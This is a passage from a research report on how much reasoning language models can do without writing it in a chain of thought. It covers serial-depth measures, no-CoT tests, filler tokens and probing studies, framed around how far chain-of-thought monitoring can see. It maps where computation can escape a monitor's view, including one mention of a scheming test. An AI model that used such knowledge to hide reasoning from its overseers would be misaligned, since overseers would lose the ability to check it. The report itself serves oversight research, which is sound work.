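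The shortest problems need four lookups, which is a fixed number, so the theorems don't explain why the models failed on them. Without a chain, the models did equally badly when the rotations came from the dial or the solvable group. They may have struggled with the long prompt and the unfamiliar names, since even with a chain the best of them got more than a third of the four-rotation problems wrong. The test shows that these models can't do four such lookups without writing them out, but not whether they could do one or two. Further tests by He and colleagues used competition mathematics, where nobody knows the ceiling.

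### What the theorems leave open for a single sub-step

The theorems are about whole chains, so any conclusion about a single sub-step is an inference. For a product of 128 elements, a model could write all the running products or only every fourth one. The shorter chain has 32 entries, and the model must do four multiplications between entries without writing the intermediate results. Because that number is fixed, a single pass of sufficient depth can do them. The chain still grows with the problem, since 256 elements would need 64 entries. Both chains are compatible with Necessity, Depth and Locality.

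So on serial tasks, a model's chain must get longer as the problem does, but it can leave out a constant fraction of the intermediate results. The theorems don't establish how large that fraction can be for any actual model.

Stricter results on chain length don't change this. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives minimum chain lengths for several problems in a simplified transformer, where each attention head reads from one position at a time. It leaves open whether chains for these problems could grow more slowly than the input and still be learnable in more realistic models of the transformer. Even if they can't, the bounds would allow a model to write only every fourth result, because the chain would still grow in proportion to the input, with 32 entries for 128 elements and 64 for 256.

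One experiment by He and colleagues seems to point the other way. They trained small transformers to write only every k-th running product, and all of these models did no better than guessing, while models that wrote every product solved the task. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain has to grow with the input. But a chain with every fourth product also grows with the input, and their four-layer models could multiply about 30 elements in a single pass, so lack of depth can't explain why models failed when they wrote every fourth product.

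The training signal is a more likely explanation. The models that managed 30 elements were trained with the correct product at every position, while those with sparse chains were given only some of the products. If so, the experiment shows that silent steps can be hard to learn directly from chains that skip results. It doesn't rule out that a model can do them, or that one that first learned the full chain could later drop some entries.

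Depth also matters when a second model checks the chain. He et al. point out that a checker that reads the chain in one pass can verify a step only if a shallow computation derives it from the question and a few earlier steps. If a model got from 37 to 200 in a single pass, a checker with similar abilities could in principle do the same. If getting from one written result to the next takes more serial work than one pass allows, the checker can't verify it without writing out the working. An ordinary transformer generating the chain couldn't have done that work silently either, so it must have guessed, recalled the result or carried the missing values in other parts of the text.

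### Measuring the depth of a network

Asymptotic results like these describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use opaque serial depth to get a number for a particular model. They first mark the interpretable points in the computation, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. They then break everything between those points into simple operations that either combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or transform one. Finally, they count the operations along the longest path.

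A sum of many numbers counts as several operations in sequence, with the numbers added in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | one multiplication, one activation function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | one multiplication, two rounds of addition, one activation function | 4 |
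| Output | one multiplication, two rounds of addition | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives 4,490 for the smallest (1 billion parameters) and 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). These figures are for the longest text each model accepts, but length makes little difference, since doubling it adds 20 in the largest model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that automates the calculation, and its results are about 28% higher than their hand calculations.

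These numbers are upper bounds. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a circuit that follows the network's own layout. A shallower one may exist, just as three rounds can replace seven multiplications in the cup example. The calculation uses only the network's design, so an untrained model gets the same figure as a trained one, even though it can't reason.

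A formula from Redwood Research puts the depth of each layer in a standard transformer at about 4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17, where d is the number of values in the activations at each position and S is the length of the text. With d at 8,192 and S at 131,072, each layer has a depth of about 52 + 17 + 17, or 86. Most of this depth comes from adding up products in matrix multiplications. These units of depth are very different from the steps a person would write, because a layer counts as 86 whether it moves the reasoning forward by one step, by several or not at all.

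The formula belongs to NLS depth, Redwood Research's version of the measure. NLS depth allows any operation on two 32-bit numbers, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Google DeepMind's. Its main contribution is a more specific rule for what counts as interpretable. A model's tokens qualify if the model originally learned to produce them by imitating text or other media that people can understand, and if its developers haven't since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training begins.

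By design, NLS depth doesn't change if training makes the chain of thought garbled, or if a developer trains a model to do several previously written steps in one forward pass. Sub-step depth would rise in the second case, because the model would do more steps between written results. Opaque serial depth is therefore an upper limit on how much a model could compute without writing it out, and doesn't measure how much it actually does.

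Redwood Research calculates that no open model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. An increase in depth is not always a cause for concern. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers, but Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in the definition, because the extra depth comes from long sequences of very small computations.

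### Diffusion, loops and hidden states

The choice of what counts as interpretable matters most for models that don't write one token at a time. DiffusionGemma, for example, is a version of Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on both the current tokens and a set of vectors that people can't read directly. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth with and without counting these intermediate states as interpretable:

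| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states interpretable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not interpretable | 608,016 |

The highest figure, 28.6 times that of the ordinary model, applies only if DiffusionGemma runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make its depth about a third as large.

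To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to the few tokens it most resembled. Restricting DiffusionGemma to its eight most probable tokens at each position, or to those with a probability of at least 3%, didn't lower its scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the more probable tokens were guesses at the final token in that position or a nearby one. This supports the lower figure, though Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how the model works and may not carry over to other designs.

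Even for ordinary models, the figures are sensitive to details. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than others. But Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has a bound well above the 13,750 that Engels and colleagues give for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Some of that gap could come from how the program counts operations.

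Other designs can increase depth without any limit on how far the hidden part goes:

- A looped transformer has the depth of one loop times the number of loops.
- A model that feeds its activations back in as input has the depth of one forward pass times the number of these hidden steps.
- A model that stores activations in a lasting memory, reads them back later and adds to them has no fixed bound, because the hidden computation can continue from one use to the next.

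In *Ceiling of a Task*, He and colleagues also prove that a fixed number of hidden steps can't get a model past the ceiling, but a number that grows with the input might. The hidden steps would then serve the same purpose as a chain of thought, except that nobody could read them.

Developers seldom publish the designs of their most capable models. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the computation graphs of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research thinks Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, and that extra depth might help explain why its chain of thought is harder to monitor. Doubling a model's depth may also more than double what it can compute in a single pass. When He and colleagues doubled the layers of their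 small transformers from four to eight, the number of elements a single pass could multiply rose from about 30 to about 110.

### Whether the limits apply at real lengths

The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* hold for inputs that are long enough. The required length depends on the model's depth and size, and He and colleagues don't calculate it for any real model, so the theorems may not apply to the prompts people actually use.

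*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gives a formula whose proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The task is to apply L functions in sequence. Each function is a table in the prompt, and looking up an entry requires both the previous result and a piece of the question. The question comes after all the tables, and each token can only use what comes before it, so the model can't combine the tables before it reads the question.

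Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with L layers can't solve this task whenever H × d × p is at most n^(1/16^L). H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the number of values each head handles, p is the number of bits per value, and n is the length of the prompt. Even a small transformer can solve the task with one more layer, and a single-layer transformer can solve it if it writes a chain of L steps.

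Rearranging the formula shows that the bound applies only to prompts of at least (H × d × p)^(16^L) tokens. For a layer with 64 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, H × d × p is 131,072, or 2^17. With one layer, the prompt would need 2^272 tokens, or about 10^82. With two layers, it would need about 10^1310. For comparison, Engels and colleagues used a length of 256,000 tokens, or about 2^18, in their calculations.

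So this bound rules out nothing at the lengths used in practice. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) has a similar problem. It proves that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions, but only if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. Its informal tests suggest that language models often get much smaller compositions wrong.

Real models fail on far smaller problems than the proofs require. In experiments by He and colleagues, two-layer transformers failed on A5 products of 16 elements and four-layer ones failed at 64, though they had seen every intermediate product in training. In practice, what a model can do in one pass seems to depend more on what it has learned than on what a circuit of its depth could compute.

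The sub-steps in ordinary problems are often only a few operations deep. Theorems neither rule out a model doing such steps silently nor show that a trained model can. The only way to find out is to make models answer without writing anything first and see how deep a problem they can solve.

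## Tests in which the model must answer without writing any steps

Researchers measure how much a model can do without writing any steps by making it answer problems immediately. They tell it not to explain, limit the length of its answer or turn off its reasoning mode in the developer's settings. The share of problems it then gets right is its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) accuracy.

A correct answer is evidence that a model carried out unwritten steps only if it wrote no reasoning and couldn't have guessed. Models sometimes write reasoning in the answer itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the Omanic questions. Guessing is harder to rule out, because a model may have learned in training which answers are likely. Researchers therefore use artificial puzzles, invented names or newly written questions.

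### Tracing a path through a star graph

Xu and colleagues used a puzzle called a star graph, which is like a railway map with several lines leading out of a central station, all with the same number of stations. The prompt lists which stations are next to each other and names the central station and the last station on one of the lines. The model must name the first station after the central one on that line.

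Because the lines have the same length and shape, the model can't identify the right one from the part near the centre. It has to trace the line, for example by starting at the far end and working back. If it guesses on a map with five lines, it is right 20% of the time.

The depth of a puzzle is the number of stations on each line, not counting the centre. At depth three, the model can get from the last station to the middle one and then to the first, which takes two lookups. A puzzle of depth seven therefore takes six lookups. Xu and colleagues left out depth two, where the answer is just the station next to the last one.

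The standard for reaching a depth is low. A model only had to clearly beat guessing on at least one of the five map sizes tested (two, three, four, five and ten lines).

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | trained from scratch on the puzzles | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | extra training on the puzzles | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | extra training on the puzzles | 5 |
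| GPT-5.4 | none | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best of the specially trained models | tested on deeper puzzles than in training | 8 |

GPT-4o is vastly larger than the small transformer but learned puzzles only two steps deeper. Size made more difference to how many lines a model could handle. The small transformer failed completely on maps with ten lines, while Qwen2.5-7B solved them perfectly at depth three. Giving the small transformer more layers or attention heads didn't get it past depth three, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain its depth limit.

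The mistakes suggest that the models were calculating rather than guessing. A model that guesses should name one of the stations next to the centre. When Xu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B puzzles deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were stations further out on the correct line. The model had apparently worked back along the line and stopped too early.

A model that solves the puzzle at a depth of seven hasn't necessarily performed six operations in sequence, because the puzzle blocks heuristics but not faster algorithms. The model could join neighbouring connections into longer stretches in parallel and then join those stretches, which would take three rounds for six lookups.

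The puzzles are hard only when a model must answer without writing any steps. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write down each station on the way back, the models solved lines of 20 stations after only 20 training updates.

### Learning short silent steps before long ones

Xu and colleagues trained each model on puzzles of a single depth and gave it only the correct final answer to learn from. None of the models trained only on depth six learned the procedure, because a model gets no credit for tracing two or three connections correctly and must find the whole procedure at once. But models that had learned from shallower puzzles could solve some puzzles of depth six, seven and eight, so they could carry out a longer procedure without writing any steps than they could learn directly.

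Models can trace many more steps when their training mixes shallow and deep problems. According to Xu and colleagues, Abulhair Saparov's group trained small transformers on such a mix of path-finding problems, and the models traced at least 15 steps in one forward pass almost perfectly. Each extra step repeats the same operation, so a model that has learned to trace two connections can build on that to trace three.

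Ordinary training data also mix shallow and deep problems, from one-line sums to long proofs in mathematical text, so a model can learn to do two operations without writing them out before it learns to do three. The five-step limit therefore applies to models trained on problems of one depth with final answers alone, and ordinary training could teach a model to do more steps this way. However, GPT-4o and the Qwen models had already been through ordinary training, and they didn't get past depth four or five without extra practice on the puzzles, perhaps because little of their earlier training resembled tracing a path.

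Long chains of thought might supply the missing practice. A model that normally writes every result could start by leaving one out and, if its answers stay correct, move on to leaving out two in a row. Xu and colleagues did this deliberately by teaching the small transformer to write out its path and then gradually removing the written steps. It then solved puzzles of depth six without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached when trained on final answers alone, but only on maps with two lines. The method didn't carry over fully to more complex maps. It is unknown whether ordinary training has the same effect on real chains of thought.

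### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Real questions often require recalling facts as well as following a procedure. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested open models on chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" has two hops. They switched off the models' reasoning and compared three conditions:

- The prompt stated the facts but replaced every name with an invented one, so the model couldn't use its memory.
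- The prompt stated no facts. Detkov and colleagues kept only chains whose individual facts the model could recall correctly when asked one at a time.
- The prompt stated the facts with their real names, so the model could use both the prompt and its memory.

Whenever the prompt contained facts, they were mixed with 16 other chains built from the same relations. Detkov and colleagues also removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, because the model might have known the connection without going through the middle. These are the results for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron:

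| Hops | Facts in the prompt, invented names | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | at least 94% | |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | 12% or less |
| 5 | 58% (Kimi) | 12% or less |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

When the prompt stated the facts using real names, the models correctly answered 36–71% of the six-hop questions, far more than in either of the other conditions. However, real names also give a model more chance to guess a plausible answer.

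For a sub-step, this difference between prompt and memory may matter as much as the number of hops. Once a model has written a result, that result works much like a fact in the prompt, so combining three numbers already on the page resembles the easier condition. Recalling one fact and using it to recall another resembles the harder condition, in which the models often failed with only two hops. Both comparisons are inferences, since Detkov and colleagues tested whole questions and not steps within a longer solution.

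### Why random graphs are harder at two hops

In a second test, Detkov and colleagues gave models a random graph of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of connections and asked about the nodes exactly one, two or three hops from a starting node. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99% of the time, but at two hops their accuracy fell to between 9% and 40%. They correctly counted the nodes at two hops at most 16% of the time and correctly listed them all at most 12% of the time.

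The same models answered every two-hop question about invented names correctly, so two hops alone can't explain the drop. Detkov and colleagues give no cause for it, but the two tasks differ in how many options the model has at each hop. In a Wikidata chain, the question specifies the relation to follow, and each relation has one answer. In a star graph, each station has only one neighbour closer to the centre. A node in the random graphs has about three neighbours, and the question doesn't specify which to follow.

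To name a node exactly two hops away, the model must choose a neighbour of the starting node, choose one of that neighbour's neighbours, and check that the result is neither the starting node nor one of its direct neighbours. Counting all such nodes is harder because the model must follow every branch, count each node only once, and leave out those it can reach in one hop. Both questions involve two hops but require more than two operations, several of which the model must do in parallel.

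Guessing may account for much of the low scores. By a rough calculation, about eight nodes lie exactly two hops from a starting node, so a randomly chosen node would be correct about 15% of the time. The weakest of the three models scored no higher than that.

A model may not have learned to take two hops even when there is only one path to follow. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on what he considers arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. Guessing gives 33.3%, and no model reliably beat that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers got about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when he added 500 tokens of background text.

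These transformers had 32 layers, far more than two lookups should need. Allen-Zhu tested them before the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant, and he recommends adding examples of reasoning from the prompt much earlier in training. A model may have more than enough layers to do steps without writing them out, even if its training hasn't taught it to do so.

### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

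In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani wrote 24 new questions, which the models couldn't have memorised, and used them to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

Four of the questions add one hop at a time. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor gave his name to the international airport of a certain city. The shortest version names the city and the longer ones describe it. The hop counts include one for the inventor, one for the number of letters and one for the element:

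| How the question identifies the city | Hops | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of them requires a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. He calls the test unsystematic. Each percentage comes from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how consistently a model answers that question rather than how well it does on questions of that depth. A single fact that the model knows poorly could cause a large drop.

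Astra may also have skipped some of the hops. One question asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins like the name of the grain used to make sake. Astra's accuracy stayed at 100% when the question instead described the grain as the one used for the national alcoholic drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. The longer version appears to require more hops, but a model might go straight from the flag to the grain because the two are strongly associated. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip steps, but thinks this unlikely for most of his questions.

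Astra gets further when the task is a sequence of lookups. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that it made no mistakes in 1,000 problems with up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the same benchmark. Xu and colleagues had expected the limits they found to persist in the strongest current models. This result makes that less certain, although Astra hasn't been shown to exceed those limits on star graphs.

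Astra's design may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), following a report in The Information, describes Astra as a looped transformer and reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the use of looping. Astra runs its layers three or four times, according to a guess in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...*. Subramani suspects that looping helps because a model that has found one fact can return to the early layers to look up the next. That would address the weakness Detkov and colleagues found in recall from memory. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, and nobody outside the company can test Astra with fewer loops.

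### Silent work measured in human time

Hop counts apply only to problems that consist of hops. To compare very different tasks, researchers can instead use the time a person needs to complete each one. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model solves half the tasks without a chain of thought.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. They determined how long each question takes people from records for some questions, small trials for others, and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against that time and found the time at which the curve crossed 50%.

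Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty without human times. They had OpenAI's o3-mini try each question eight times with a chain of thought, and used the length of the shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. The horizon in minutes doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Another study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that models could reason about in writing. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

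The three-minute estimate for GPT-5.5 is rough, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. It could be too high because some benchmarks test recall of facts, which may take a person a long time and a model hardly any. It could also be too low because models trained to reason in writing rarely answer at once, so they may be able to do more than they showed. On benchmarks that require a longer answer, such as a program, a model can also use the part of the answer it has already written, so not all of its intermediate work is unwritten.

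Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and few tasks were long enough to make it fail, so the fitted curve was almost flat. On the benchmarks with short answers, the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got a horizon of about 19 minutes. They conclude that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes using only mathematics. By either estimate, Astra has already passed the 7 minutes that Ward and colleagues predicted for 2028.

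A reader of the post objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every task of more than two hours, and that the data only support a horizon above 8 minutes. The objection seems right, because the upper limit comes mostly from the assumed failures. With three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten, the middle estimate roughly doubles and the upper limit rises to about five hours.

The length of task that Astra completes 80% of the time depends much less on the imaginary benchmarks, at about 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them. This may be the more useful number for sub-steps, because a long solution needs nearly all of its steps to be right. A model that got each unwritten step right 94% of the time and never corrected a mistake would complete 20 steps without an error only 29% of the time. A model may therefore have good reason to write out a step that it could usually get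 right without writing.

Even a reliable horizon wouldn't measure the depth of a silent step. According to Subramani, the questions that Astra often gets wrong would take a person who knows the facts less than two minutes, well within Astra's supposed horizon. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Astra's was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and about 24 minutes on one set of mathematics problems. A task can take a person a long time because it is wide, meaning that it has many small, independent calculations, which a model can do at the same time.

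Depth probably still matters. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...* estimates from open models that the horizon doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, going from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to Astra's 15 to 40 minutes would take about 1.8 to 2.7 times as many layers. This is close to Redwood Research's guess that Astra is two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The 1.3 figure comes from experiments with several confounding factors, and rerunning the same layers probably adds less than new layers would.

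### Dots and numbers between the question and the answer

Some tests don't let the model reason in words but still give it extra tokens to work with, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. These filler tokens carry no information about the problem, but the model runs all its layers at each of them. An early layer at one dot can look up a fact, and a later layer at the next dot can use it. Filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence, as written results do.

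Early models gained nothing from this. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that two large open models do, although nobody had trained them for it:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
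| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambling the numbers or letters made it less helpful. Filler before the question made no difference, because the model had not yet processed it. Very long filler reduced the models' performance. Qwen 3 480B benefited little from filler, improving slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

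The equations are the most surprising case because each step depends on the one before. In a typical problem, the model must multiply a number, subtract from the product, multiply the result and subtract again. If filler adds no depth, it shouldn't help with a problem that is too deep for the model, so these problems were probably not too deep for DeepSeek V3. It may have had too few positions to do the work, and the hidden values that Brauer and colleagues decoded at the dots fit this explanation.

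Filler also helps some of the strongest models answer questions that require chaining facts together. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of three-hop questions without filler and 34% after a count to 300. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose about 12 percentage points from 77% with 500 filler tokens. It gained about 4 points on multiple-choice science questions, but ten filler tokens lowered its score on a test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

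Filler has limits that written steps don't. It didn't help the small transformers that He and colleagues tested on long A5 products, which are too deep to compute in one forward pass.

A long chain of thought gives a model more room than these tests in one respect: most of its words don't carry intermediate results, so the model could use them as filler while it works on something else. Brauer and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, a later model that does reason in writing. When they told it not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% with 25 numbers as filler. But the dots and numbers in this test were obvious filler, and the test doesn't show whether models use ordinary sentences in the same way.

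### From a forced answer to a step in a free chain

A model that must answer at once can't write out intermediate steps. In a normal chain of thought, the same model can write an intermediate result, such as 42, before the next one, 37, even if it could have gone straight to 37. Ward and colleagues point out that some models write out reasoning they don't need, and that the horizons in their paper measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing it out, not how much it actually does that way.

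The tests could also misjudge what a model can do inside a long solution. A silent step might be easier there than in a bare question, because earlier written results work like facts in the prompt and the surrounding words may act as filler. It might also be harder, because the relevant numbers may be thousands of tokens apart. In Allen-Zhu's test, 500 tokens of background text removed most of a small model's advantage over guessing. The fairest test would stop a model partway through a real solution, give it everything written so far and make it produce a later result at once. None of these studies did that. They make it plausible that a strong model in 2026 can do two or three operations silently when the inputs are in the text, but they don't show how often it does so when it is free to write them down.

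## Evidence from inside the model: calculation, recall or guess

An answer such as 37 looks the same whether the model calculated, recalled or guessed it. To find out which it did, researchers have to examine the model's activations and see what changing them does.

### Probes, lenses and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a value from activations. To look for the 42, you would run the model on thousands of similar problems, record the activations at one layer and one position in the text, and train the probe to predict the first product from them. If the probe gets the product right on new problems, those activations contain information about it.

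A lens turns activations into words. A model's final operation converts the top layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that same operation to a lower layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also accounts for the usual effect of the layers in between, and can often detect an idea several layers earlier than the logit lens.

Patching changes the activations instead of reading them. You run the model on two problems that differ in one detail, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the model was using something in the activations you replaced.

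### Why a readable value may not be a used one

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used these tools on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". With the J-lens, they could read the state at the city's name from about layer 7 and at the last word from layer 23. When they swapped in another state at the city's name, the model gave that state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last word worked at most 8% of the time, and in the Dallas example it made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The model therefore works out the capital from the state at the city's name, even though the state is also readable at the last word.

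A probe can also succeed by reading the inputs. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) changed one number or word at a time in mathematics problems and found that every change left a trace in the activations at the end of the prompt, even a change to a colour in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that seems to find a sum may therefore be computing it from traces of the numbers being added.

Failing to find a value inside a model is also weak evidence that the model skipped it. Merin trained ordinary probes to read a digit that the model only had to copy from the question. The probes were right 12–27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But when he compared prompts that differed only in that digit, he could identify it at least 79% of the time on average in each of four models, so the digit was there and the ordinary probes had missed it.

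### Using one recalled fact to reach another

The Dallas question comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by its developer, Anthropic. The researchers built a simplified substitute for the model, made of parts that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced which parts led to the answer "Austin". One route went from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To test this route in the real model, they suppressed the activations for Texas and added those for California, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

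Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut working alongside the two-step route, so a single answer can be partly worked out and partly recalled. The study doesn't show how common either route is. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

Merin tested the same kind of step on a larger scale. He asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city, using 1,038 cities the model knew. He first removed anything that merely reflected the city's name, then replaced the country in the activations at that name. The model gave the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, while random changes of the same kind had almost no effect. The activations therefore encoded a country the model never wrote, and the answer depended on it. This is the kind of evidence needed to show a silent step,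 although these were standalone questions and not parts of a long chain of thought.

When there are more than two hops, the order in which values appear is less tidy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops in two older open models. They copied activations into a second prompt and let the model continue, to see which names came out. If models work through the hops one by one, the first intermediate name should appear in an earlier layer than the final answer. These are the average layers at which each first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly:

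| Model | Hops | First intermediate name (at the question's subject) | Final answer (at the last word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the answer to a four-hop question appears before the first intermediate name. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once, which gives a kind of intuition about the answer, and that later layers select among those facts. That would be closer to a heuristic shortcut than to a calculation. But GPT-J doesn't show this reversed order in this comparison, and it answered only 42 of the four-hop questions correctly.

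A model that reaches an answer early may also still have used the steps in between. In *MicroLens*, questions about cities outside the United States looked like memorised shortcuts because, at the last word, the capital usually became readable no later than the country did. But replacing the country at the city's name changed the answer to the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. This replacement should have had little effect if the model had gone straight from city to capital.

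*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, and excluded those whose answers a model might have picked up from names appearing together in its training text. Models could still answer some of the remaining questions without writing out any reasoning, but their accuracy varied greatly between types of question and stayed well below what they achieved with a chain of thought. The study didn't go beyond two hops because accuracy was already so low.

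In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for some of these failures. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them combined into two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had appeared in combinations during training. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the model always failed, even though it had learned both facts.

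By layer 5, the model had completed the first step, finding the intermediate entity. Replacing that entity's activations with those for the same entity from another fact did not spoil correct answers. The errors arose in the upper layers. When a fact appears alone, the lower layers find its answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must look up the second fact, which the model had not learned to do there for facts it had seen only alone.

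A model can compute an intermediate result without writing it out and still fail to use it. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by looping the model, or running the same layers twice, which let it use what its lower layers had learned for the second fact too. This fits Subramani's suggestion that looping helps GPT-6 Astra chain facts, although Zhang and colleagues used a much smaller model.

### Carrying out arithmetic without writing it

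Memorised associations are less of a problem with arithmetic, because researchers can change the numbers. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to answer problems such as "a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d" without writing out the steps. When the steps always came in the order needed to solve them, the model got every problem of up to five steps right. It also solved 99% of six-step and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had trained only on problems of at most five steps.

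Patching showed that the model worked through the steps in order, computing each result at the end of its step and using it in the next step at a higher layer. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by limiting how far back each token could attend. Each step took six tokens, and a model limited to the last six tokens failed completely. Its accuracy recovered quickly once it could attend to tokens in the previous step. The model was taking several silent steps in a row, as this report defines them.

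The result changed when the steps came in varying order. Accuracy fell sharply, and the model appeared to string the numbers together with their signs without working out each variable. Take these two problems:

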